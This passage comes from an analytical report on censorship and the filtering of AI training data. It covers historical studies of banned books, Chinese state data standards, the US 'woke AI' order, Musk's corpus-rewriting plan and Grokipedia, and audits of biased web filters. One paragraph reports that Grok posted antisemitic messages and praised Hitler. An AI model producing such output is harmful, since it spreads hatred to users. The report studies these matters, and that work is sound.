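| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
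| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The Paris index cut the printing of listed authors by about two-thirds. Most indexes had a larger effect where the issuer could enforce them. The result for the Roman index is less certain, because the ban had no clear effect on the number of editions and because listed authors were already doing slightly better than unlisted ones before the ban.

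Becker and colleagues found no clear effect in Spain or Portugal. They think the Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, had already frightened printers away from such authors, so the later index had almost nothing left to reduce. If so, a study covering 1551 onward would miss most of censorship's effect in Spain.

The estimates have two weaknesses, which would bias them in opposite directions. The researchers could not match individual titles reliably, so they treated every listed author as completely banned, although Catholic authorities had banned all the works of only about 65% of them. This probably leads the researchers to underestimate the bans' effect. Printers may also have replaced banned authors with permitted ones, which would increase the number of works printed in the comparison group and lead the researchers to overestimate the effect.

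A ban could also change where people chose to live. In *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022), the same researchers found that German cities that kept printing authors listed on the Index attracted more famous people. This is weaker evidence, because a tolerant or prosperous city could have attracted both printers and thinkers regardless of the ban.

### Scholars who changed subject

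A ban on existing books matters more if it changes what the next generation writes. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies this effect using data on 2,944 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. The data include the number of editions of each scholar's work in modern library catalogues and whether the scholar's name appears in the Index of Forbidden Books.

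Italian scholarship declined sharply. The median Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 93 publications, compared with 77 for the median scholar in Britain and Ireland. By 1680–1749, the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the median in Britain and Ireland had risen to 137.

The Church mostly censored prominent people. The median censored scholar of 1470–1539 had nearly 1,200 publications, about 13 times the median for all Italian scholars. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about six. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that talented people moved into safer subjects, as Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics for canon law. The counts include editions printed long after an author's death, so they partly measure later fame.

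No uncensored Italy exists for comparison, so the two economists simulated one. In their model, each generation of authors reads some of the previous generation's books, keeps the best ideas and adds a new one. Printers specialise in either "compliant" or "revolutionary" books, depending on which kind looks better to them. Without censorship, revolutionary knowledge develops according to

*k′* = (1 + *ν*) × *k* × *m* × *μ*

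where *k* is its quality now, *k′* is its quality a generation later, *m* is the share of books that are revolutionary, *μ* is the number of books a person reads and *ν* is the contribution of new ideas. Censorship removes some of the revolutionary books before anyone can learn from them, which lowers *k′*. The next revolutionary manuscripts are then worse, fewer printers choose them, and *m* falls as well. A modest rate of removal can therefore have a large effect after several generations.

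In the simulation, censoring 18% of revolutionary books reduced the share of revolutionary authors from 52% in 1470–1539 to 29% in 1680–1749. Without censorship, the share would have risen to 62%, and the average logarithm of publications per scholar in the final period would have been 43% higher (27% to 59% under alternative assumptions).

The 43% is an increase on a logarithmic scale. The simulated average rises from 4.2 to 6.0, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications. This effect is much larger than that of avoiding Italy's economic decline, which in the model raises the average by 12% on the same scale.

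Blasutto and de la Croix attribute about half of the loss to missing books and half to people moving into compliant work. In the exact calculation, the lower quality of books of each kind accounts for 68% of the loss and the move towards compliant books for 83%, while an interaction between the two offsets 51%. Dividing the interaction proportionally between the two effects gives the roughly equal split.

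These results all depend on the model. It has some support, because when the researchers switched censorship off and lowered the starting level of knowledge to match Britain's, it followed later British output fairly closely. But its main version leaves out fear of the Inquisition, so its estimate of the damage from removing books may include damage done by the threat of prison. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, needs fewer assumptions. It compares Venetian printers who had specialised in transgressive books before 1547, when censorship there tightened, with printers who had not. According to Blasutto and de la Croix, it too found lasting effects on publishing.

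### What fear did to Qing society

The Qing persecutions let researchers study fear more directly, because officials punished a few writers in some places and none in others. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, examined 86 cases of persecution between 1661 and 1788, excluding those that involved open rebellion or court politics. They compared prefectures (administrative districts) before and after their first case, and compared them with prefectures that had not yet had a case or never did.

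They mainly measured the number of local charities, such as orphanages and soup kitchens, which depended on people from different families working together. After a prefecture's first case, the number fell by an average of 38% relative to the comparison prefectures. The gap widened for four decades and was still there in the early twentieth century. The state had no reason to suppress these charities. Xue and Koyama attribute the decline to educated people withdrawing from public life, since anyone they dealt with might report them. Their earlier paper, *The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue, 2015), found that fewer people sat the civil service examinations after persecutions.

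Xue and Koyama argue that chance played a large part in the cases, though they acknowledge that the cases were not a natural experiment. The emperor punished one man for a line of verse about a "clear wind", because the word for "clear" was also the name of the dynasty. He spared another who had used the same phrase, remarking that it was common in poetry. His whims help explain which reports became cases. But the reports themselves tended to come from places with more literate people, so the researchers compared prefectures that had looked alike beforehand.

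They also found that, among people who reached school age in the early twentieth century, when only about 15% could read, literacy was 5 percentage points lower in affected prefectures. The difference was largest when villages organised their own schools and much smaller after the state took over schooling in the 1930s. People in those prefectures also express less trust in others today.

To argue that persecution caused these later differences, Xue and Koyama used each prefecture's distance from the old Manchu capital and from the nearest Manchu garrison. Distance from either made the emperor more suspicious of a place. The argument works only if distance affected literacy and trust only through persecution. That is hard to believe over two centuries, because distance also goes with differences in trade, climate and local history. The evidence for the fall in charities is stronger.

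### What schoolbooks did to beliefs

Governments also change what people must study. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' views. Provinces adopted them in different years, and each switched completely from one entering class to the next. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students from the same province who had started high school a year or more apart, and accounted for other trends using provinces where the textbook did not change.

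Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets. All these changes were in the direction the government wanted. They amounted to about 10–20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th.

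The reform had no statistically significant effect on national identity, and attitudes to environmental protection moved slightly against its aims. Students made fewer risky investments, which fits their greater suspicion of markets, but their political activity hardly changed.

The students did not give the approved answers about the environment, which suggests that they were not simply repeating approved answers on every subject. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the books seem to have affected the particular attitudes they addressed. The provinces did not adopt the books at random, but views changed abruptly with the first class to use them. A bigger limitation is that these were some of the best students in China. They had learned the textbook unusually well, and they may also have had better access to other sources than most people their age.

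Such effects can last a lifetime. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans who had grown up under the Nazis with older and younger Germans. One survey question, given as an example in Voigtländer and Voth's *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews exploited their status as victims for financial gain. People who grew up under the regime were two to three times as likely as the whole population to give extreme answers across many such questions. Their average views were also more negative, so a few fanatics do not explain the result.

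People born in the same years shared the Hitler Youth, the war and defeat as well as a syllabus, and there is no group of Germans of the same age who attended ordinary schools to compare them with. Geographical evidence helps a little in isolating the effect of schooling. Voigtländer and Voth report that the increase in anti-Semitism was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, and they conclude that indoctrination works best where it builds on existing prejudice. But parents in those districts may have taught their children the same views at home. Voigtländer and Voth also think schools probably mattered more than radio or cinema.

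### Fear, friction and flooding

Modern censors often leave forbidden material within reach of anyone who makes an effort. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, explains why this can still work by distinguishing three methods:

- *Fear* deters people from writing or reading something by threatening punishment.
- *Friction* makes information slower, dearer or more troublesome to get, for example by blocking a website or pushing it down the search results.
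- *Flooding* surrounds the information with so much other material that few people notice it.

Roberts argues that the Chinese government uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and other influential people, because threatening everyone would draw attention to what it wants to hide. For the general public, the government relies on friction and flooding. When a page fails to load, the cause may just be a technical fault, and most people will read something else instead of finding out.

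*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) measured which social media posts Chinese censors deleted. The researchers' software downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 services soon after people wrote them, and later checked which were gone. The censors had deleted about 13%. Posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets were much more likely to be deleted, even when they supported the government. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to be deleted than praise. The censors also removed pornography and criticism of themselves.

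Downloading posts in this way misses anything a website blocks before publication. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers therefore wrote their own posts, varied the contents at random and submitted them to 100 sites. The results again suggested that censors mainly target collective action. But the original data are from 2011, and China has tightened its controls since, so censors may no longer tolerate criticism as they did then.

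The three researchers studied flooding using leaked emails from a local propaganda office. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017) estimates that government workers across the country posted about 448 million social media comments a year while posing as ordinary users. Most of the comments praised the country or changed the subject, and very few answered critics. The national total is an extrapolation from one district, but the emails are good evidence of the method.

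### Whether access undoes censorship

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether friction is the only thing that keeps people from reading censored material. They gave free software for reaching blocked websites to some of about 1,800 university students in Beijing and compared them over 18 months with students who did not get it.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then spent four months encouraging some students to read these sites, partly with paid quizzes whose answers were in foreign news coverage. These students began reading the sites regularly and continued after the payments stopped. They came to know more about events that Chinese media had censored, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic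 about the economy.

Demand seems to have been low at first because the students underestimated how useful the uncensored news would be, and they changed their minds once they had read some. They passed some of what they learned to their roommates, but too little for the information to spread far by itself. Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship system could survive even if many more people gained uncensored access.

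Random assignment makes this the most convincing of the studies on belief. However, its subjects were students in one city, and the experiment encouraged them to read particular news coverage. Other uncensored material might have affected them differently.

### When a block backfires

People respond differently when a censor takes away something they already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, followed users before and after the block. Roughly half stopped using the service, but many of the rest installed VPNs to keep sharing photographs.

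Hobbs and Roberts estimate that China's 2014 block of Instagram led millions of people to acquire a VPN, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Although they had shown little interest in politics before, some began following Chinese activists and reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

Some people may have wanted a VPN to read about the Hong Kong protests, which coincided with the block, but that can't easily explain why so many long-standing Instagram users got one just as Instagram stopped working. The block backfired because it suddenly took away something these people used habitually, and they wanted it back that day. The students in Chen and Yang's study had mostly grown up without the blocked sites and didn't miss them.

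### Which effects carry over to a filtered corpus

The damage that Xue and Koyama found has no direct counterpart in data filtering, because a filter alone does not frighten people. The same is true of the half of the Italian loss that Blasutto and de la Croix attribute to people choosing safer work. But fear and deletion by government censors can still skew the text that a crawler collects. If Chinese censors still behave as they did in 2011, a corpus of Chinese social media would contain many complaints about officials and very little about how people organised against them, even if the developer filtered nothing.

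The other half of the Italian loss is the closest match to filtering training data, because it came from later authors having fewer books to learn from. But it built up over generations. In the simulation, the gain from removing censorship was 8.5% in the first period after the Index began, 22% in the next and 43% in the last. Filtering one model's corpus removes text once, so the loss would accumulate in the same way only if people and later models learned from text the filtered model had written.

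The schoolbook studies measure the combined effect of removing some material and adding a preferred account in its place, which is closer to filtering combined with upsampling than to filtering alone. The size of the effect also doesn't transfer to models. Chinese students could compare the textbook with what they heard from their parents or read online, while a model in pretraining has only the corpus. That could make a model easier to influence than a student, but the filtered facts may survive elsewhere in the corpus. Only experiments on models can settle which of these matters more.

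Chen and Yang's result weakens one defence of leaving developers alone, which is that anyone who distrusts a model can consult another source. The students in Beijing had free access to another source, and most of them ignored it even though they knew that their government censored the news. Someone who gets a fluent answer from a filtered model has even less reason to look elsewhere. The Instagram users reacted because their service stopped working overnight. A developer might provoke a similar reaction by releasing a version that can no longer discuss a subject its users care about, but not by leaving that subject out from the start.

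## What governments and owners have asked of training data

The Chinese government has published detailed rules for training data, the US government has set conditions for the models it buys, and Elon Musk has announced that his company would rewrite the text its models learn from. These rules and announcements are good evidence of what governments and owners want, but much weaker evidence of what developers did. Evidence of that comes mostly from the developers' own technical reports.

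### China's two data standards

In April 2025 China's market regulator and its standards agency issued two national standards for generative AI, and both took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45652 is the *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). GB/T 45654 covers the whole service and defines the banned content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

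The main duties in GB/T 45652 follow the order in which a developer prepares a corpus:

1. The developer assesses each source before collecting from it, and leaves out any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit.
2. It records where everything came from. For a website this means the address, and for a purchased dataset the name, the supplier and the contract.
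3. It filters all the training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and records the results. For text it needs a library of sensitive words and a classifier, and it must build such tools separately for each language.
4. If it uses foreign data, it mixes in a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch of training.

The 5% limit can remove a great deal of harmless text because it applies to whole sources, which GB/T 45654 defines as domain names, data providers, open datasets or something similar. Suppose a newspaper's website has 10,000 articles and 600 of them contain banned content. The site fails at 6%, and the developer loses the other 9,400 articles too, much as the Roman Index banned everything by certain authors. But if the same articles were part of an open dataset of ten million pages, the dataset would be the source. The 600 articles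 would be far too few to disqualify it, and the developer would have to find them by filtering.

Another clause suggests that a "source" is meant to be a large collection. It requires each type of data, such as text in one language, to come from several sources that each supply at least 1% of it. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text. No developer could comply while counting every website as a separate source, so the clause probably makes sense only if a whole web crawl can count as one. That reading makes the 5% limit much easier to meet.

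The rule on foreign data affects the balance of a corpus without removing anything, though neither standard sets a ratio of foreign to domestic data. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here covers everything outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A developer who uses Taiwanese newspapers must therefore balance them with mainland text, which the state has already censored.

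The record-keeping rules could help future historians, as the Qing court's paperwork did. A developer who follows them will have a list of its sources and notes on what its filters did. However, these records are for assessors, and the standard does not require the developer to publish them or to keep the documents it filters out. For fine-tuning data, the standard requires prompt deletion of "intermediate or temporary data" produced during filtering. It is unclear whether that phrase covers the removed documents.

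### What counts as illegal content

Appendix A of GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, and 29 of them count as illegal or unhealthy content in training data. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as defamation or breach of privacy. The other eight come under the heading of content that violates the "socialist core values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Several of these eight are openly political:

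- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image;
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability; and
- spreading false and harmful information.

The same group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which safety filters in many countries would also target. Its last item covers anything else that Chinese laws and regulations prohibit.

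The appendix gives no test for what harms the national image, so an accurate report of a famine or a massacre might count. A filter that removed such reports would restrict access to information and so meet Ball and Hackemann's human-rights criterion for misuse, but a filter for leaked medical records would not meet it. The standard has developers remove both kinds of material under one heading. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, notes this mixture in its introduction, describing a definition of safety that covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

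Under GB/T 45654, the keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the core-values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so developers can allot the other three-quarters of the list as they like. They should also update the list at least once a week. Developers don't pretrain large models that often, so a new keyword can affect only the next corpus. Until then, it is useful mainly for screening what users type and what the model answers.

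The standard requires developers to test the model on at least 500 questions that it should *not* refuse, covering China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Chinese models still refuse many political questions, but a model that had never read about the country's political system would do badly on this test. Developers therefore can't satisfy the standard by deleting every sensitive subject. Together with the standard's restrictions on content, the test favours viewpoint filtering, in which the developer keeps the subject and removes the unwanted accounts of it.

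### What the inspections would detect

Under GB/T 45652, an inspector draws at least 4,000 items at random from the training data and reads them. At least 96% must be free of banned content, so up to 160 items in a sample of 4,000 may fail. In a sample of that size, a corpus with 5% banned content would average about 200 failures and almost always fail the inspection, while one with 3% would average about 120 and almost always pass.

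The standard has a stricter check at an earlier stage. An inspector draws at least 1,000 items from the filtered data, and none may contain illegal or unhealthy information unless the developer has recorded the item and kept it out of training. If a fraction *p* of the items contain such information and no exception applies, the chance that a sample of 1,000 passes is (1 − *p*)^1000.

| Banned content in the corpus | Chance of passing the 4,000-item check | Chance of passing the 1,000-item check |
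|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | almost 100% | 78% |
| 0.1% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 0.5% | almost 100% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 99.98% | almost 0 |
| 4% | 52% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

Political criticism is usually a small part of a corpus, so the 4,000-item check gives developers little reason to remove it. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the million documents (0.5%) criticised the government. If all of that criticism counted as banned, an inspector would expect to find about 20 banned documents among the 4,000 and would pass the corpus even if the developer had done no political filtering.

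The 1,000-item check is much harder for the same corpus to pass. Unfiltered, the corpus would fail more than 99% of the time. Once the filter had removed 95% of the criticism, about 0.025% of the remaining documents would be critical, and the corpus would pass about 78% of the time. A developer who takes this check seriously therefore needs a political filter with high recall.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise all the banned content they see. If they missed half of it, the unfiltered corpus would pass the stricter check about 8% of the time. Both checks count only the banned text that remains, so neither penalises a developer for also removing a great deal of harmless text. Sanbao's book collectors in Zhejiang had the same incentive.

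An automated check also covers at least a tenth of the data, using keywords or classifiers, and 98% of the data checked must pass. With so much data, sampling error hardly matters. But if the developer runs the check with the same classifier and threshold that it used for filtering, the corpus will pass however much banned text the classifier missed, because the classifier has already removed almost everything it could flag.

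The drafters made the inspections much stricter while developing the standard. The 2024 draft had no 5% limit on sources, and inspectors only had to draw 100 processed items and confirm that each had a record of the search for risky content. The final version raised the sample to 1,000 and required the items themselves to be clean.

### Whether Chinese developers follow the standards

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. China's related standard on labelling AI-generated content is a plain GB, which means it is mandatory (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The recommended standards still have some force because providers need to file their services with the authorities. Under the document that preceded GB/T 45654, providers were to assess themselves against its rules and submit the report when they filed (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical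 Documentation)*, 2024, translation archived by AGORA). GB/T 45654 also lists filing and registration among its uses.

The big developers almost certainly know the rules, since they helped draft them. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company worked on both standards, and DeepSeek worked on GB/T 45654. An institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

However, CSET (2025) said in its summary of the standards that it was unclear how closely companies would follow them in the rush to release new models. By 19 December 2025, seven weeks after GB/T 45652 took effect, CSET had also not found a public copy of the final standard, and without one outsiders could not check whether companies complied.

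On paper, the 2025 standards dropped one political restriction. The 2024 document banned training on any information that the authorities had blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. Now a page from a blocked foreign website is no longer off limits merely because the site is blocked, though its content must still pass the filters.

The best evidence of actual practice comes from DeepSeek and predates both standards. In its 2024 paper on the V2 model, quoted in Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 15*, the company wrote that "we identify and filter out contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures". It said it did this to keep the model from showing unnecessary bias on controversial subjects. DeepSeek reported that V2 then did worse than its rivals on one set of moral questions in a standard benchmark. It linked those questions to American values and attributed the result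 to the filter. Three people who answered 420 of the questions for the company often disagreed with the official answers and with one another, so the questions are a poor measure of moral knowledge.

DeepSeek's statement is an unusually direct admission of viewpoint filtering in pretraining. It doesn't establish that the government asked for the filter, and the company published neither the filtering rule nor examples of the removed text. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, suspects that "debiasing" in China often means bringing a model closer to the Party's view. DeepSeek may also have wanted a model that did not repeat the moral assumptions of American websites. Both could be true, and outsiders can't tell which kind of text the filter mostly removed without seeing that text.

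### A binding rule for AI companions

China's general regulation on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has been in force since August 2023. According to the text published by Digital Watch, Article 4 requires services to uphold the core socialist values. Its provision on selecting training data calls for measures against discrimination.

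Newer draft rules apply the values to the data itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published them on 27 December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025) gives the draft's clause on data in English. Providers were to train on data that fitted the core socialist values and reflected the best of traditional Chinese culture.

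Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the final rules, which appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Article 11 requires training data, expressly including pretraining data, to have lawful sources and comply with the law and the core socialist values. The final rules drop the demand for traditional culture. This change matters because developers could have met that demand only by making sure the corpus contained enough approved text, whereas they can meet a ban by removing text.

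The draft by the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) provided for warnings and suspension of the service where no other law set a penalty. The final version adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for providers who refuse to correct a violation or whose case is serious, and up to twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to close the service would hurt a company that can afford to pretrain a model much more than these fines would.

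The rule is also narrow. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, provided they involve no continuing emotional interaction. It applies to providers when they process training data, so it may not reach the pretraining data behind the many companion apps that presumably run on another company's model. But a company that uses one pretrained model for both a companion and a general assistant would have to filter the corpus for both. Providers must include their handling of training data in the safety assessments they submit to provincial regulators, so officials will receive some account of it.

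### Corpora built by the state

A government can also supply the training text. Li (2024), of the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, proposes this in *Reflections on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era*. Li argues that the political leanings of a model's answers depend mainly on its corpus, and calls for a national strategy to build an open Chinese corpus with the "correct political direction". Li wants the corpus to serve users abroad as well, to strengthen China's influence over international opinion. This is one scholar's proposal, but it states the political motive more frankly than official standards do.

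The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has announced a "mainstream values corpus" for training AI, and the name leaves little doubt that it is meant to teach models those values. The announcement alone doesn't show which developers have used the corpus or how much of their training data it makes up. Developers would have a practical reason to use it, because text from the Party's own newspaper should easily pass the 5% source limit and would count towards the required domestic share.

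Most of the Chinese state's effort seems to have other aims. On 17 July 2026, China presented the Aocang corpus, a national store of scientific data, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it through its science library, with almost 100 other institutions. In The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows*, the head of a state-affiliated research academy describes high-quality data as part of the competition in AI, alongside models and computing power. The newspaper also reports that much of China's data is scattered among companies and government departments that don't share it.

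Progress on public corpora has been slow. In *Building, Sharing and Opening Public AI Corpora*, Wang, He and Zheng (2026) studied local governments and found that the work was still exploratory. Officials often did not understand what a corpus was for, had little incentive to share data, lacked the skills, or feared being held responsible for a security problem. Vague rules commonly produce this fear, which helps the state control what people publish but also makes its own officials reluctant to share text.

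### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when people ask for facts. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

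The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued the guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025. Agencies must obtain basic documents from a vendor, including a usage policy and a summary of the model, system or data, and users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies that want more detail can ask about the vendor's pretraining and post-training, its tests for bias and any changes other companies have made to the model.

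Neither document specifies what a developer should remove from a corpus or add to it. They affect pretraining only indirectly. An agency can ask what a vendor did during pretraining, and a vendor that secretly filtered its corpus to favour one party would seem to violate the neutrality principle, so the order could discourage hidden viewpoint filtering. The order also directs the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

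The objection is that the order's definition of neutrality favors one side. Its main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. These are also subjects of ordinary academic research. A cautious vendor might remove that research from its corpus, especially since a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for taking the model out of service.

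Defenders of the order can reply that any customer may choose what to buy, and that it leaves the private market alone. The sanction is certainly much milder than a Chinese regulator's power to close a service. Vendors can also comply far more cheaply by writing a separate system prompt for government customers than by filtering the corpus, so filtering is probably the least likely response.

### Musk's plan and Grokipedia

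The most ambitious announcement came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on his social network X. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false and accused Grok of parroting the established media. On 21 June he wrote on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain on the result. He also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true.

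Musk's stated reason was that every existing model had been trained on too much uncorrected rubbish. Developers who filter for quality would agree, and they already use models to rephrase training text. In 2025, Moonshot AI described doing this for its Kimi K2 model to get more value from good sources. Musk's plan differed because he alone would have decided what counted as an error, and so what to filter out, upsample or write anew. He announced it shortly after objecting to a political answer.

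xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, which was far too soon for it to be the product of this plan. Reflection's filtered corpus for Beam held 6.7 trillion tokens of English web text. Rewriting that much text in the 18 days between Musk's post and the release would have meant generating more than 4 million tokens a second, and would have left no time to train on it.

The change xAI is known to have made that summer was to the chatbot's run-time instructions. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologised, blamed instructions that had encouraged the bot to be blunt and unafraid of offending people, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

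xAI's model card for Grok 4, a short technical description published in August 2025, lists the pretraining data as public internet text, data from other companies, data from users and contractors, and "internally generated data". xAI also says it removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter for quality and safety. The internally generated data could include rewritten history, but it could just as well be mathematics problems. The card is too vague to confirm the plan or rule it out for later models.

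Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to a public result. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that much of it was highly derivative of Wikipedia, although its articles were a good deal longer. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from their Wikipedia counterparts than other articles did. Grokipedia also cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

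Grokipedia is strong evidence that xAI can rewrite a reference work on a large scale, and that it rewrote political subjects most heavily, but not that it pretrained a model on the result. Grokipedia would also be a small part of a modern training corpus. If its average article had 10,000 tokens, the launch version would have about 9 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the text that Reflection kept for Beam. Repeating it seven times, the most the Olmo 3 team chose for its best documents, would raise its share to about 0.9%.

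Grokipedia's influence may not depend on xAI's own training, because anyone can crawl a public website. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers on several subjects. ChatGPT can search the web while it answers, so it may have cited the site without OpenAI having trained on it. Even so, text commissioned by one owner reached users of a competitor's product within three months of the site's launch.

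## Audits of what ordinary filters remove

Researchers run filters on web text and compare the text removed with the text kept, because official standards and owners' announcements don't show what a filter does to a corpus. Most of the filters studied so far target pornography, abuse or badly written pages, and nobody has shown that their developers had a political aim. Even so, many of them remove text by or about some groups at higher rates than text by or about others.

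### A blocklist borrowed from a search engine

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 scan of the web. One of its filters dropped every document that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list's compilers had wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where an unnecessary block does little harm. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and examined the documents it had removed.

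The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

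They also estimated the dialect of each document, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data.

| Most likely dialect | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

At these rates, filtering multiplies the ratio of White-aligned to African American English by about 1.6 (0.938/0.58). The political filter in the earlier worked example multiplied the ratio of praise to criticism by almost 20.

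The blocklist also explains only a small part of the imbalance in C4, where 0.07% of documents are in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the scarcity must have other causes, such as who publishes web pages, C4's other filters, or a dialect model that was trained on tweets and may fail to detect the dialect in longer texts.

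The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed debates about same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

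### Filters for harm and filters for quality

Developers can choose other filters, whose biases differ. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 documents. They identified the people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" in their results covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

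| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The two harm filters removed women's names more often than men's, but this barely changed the balance. The samples mentioned 3.84 Western men for every Western woman before filtering and 3.92 after the word-list filter. The Reddit-based quality filter changed the ratio more, lowering it to about 3.2.

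Part of the gap comes from what the harm filters were designed to catch. Among the Western women whose names these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that a developer may reasonably want less pornography in a corpus.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based quality filter removed 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of the ones the harm filters flagged. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of sentences and still kept 69% of the flagged ones.

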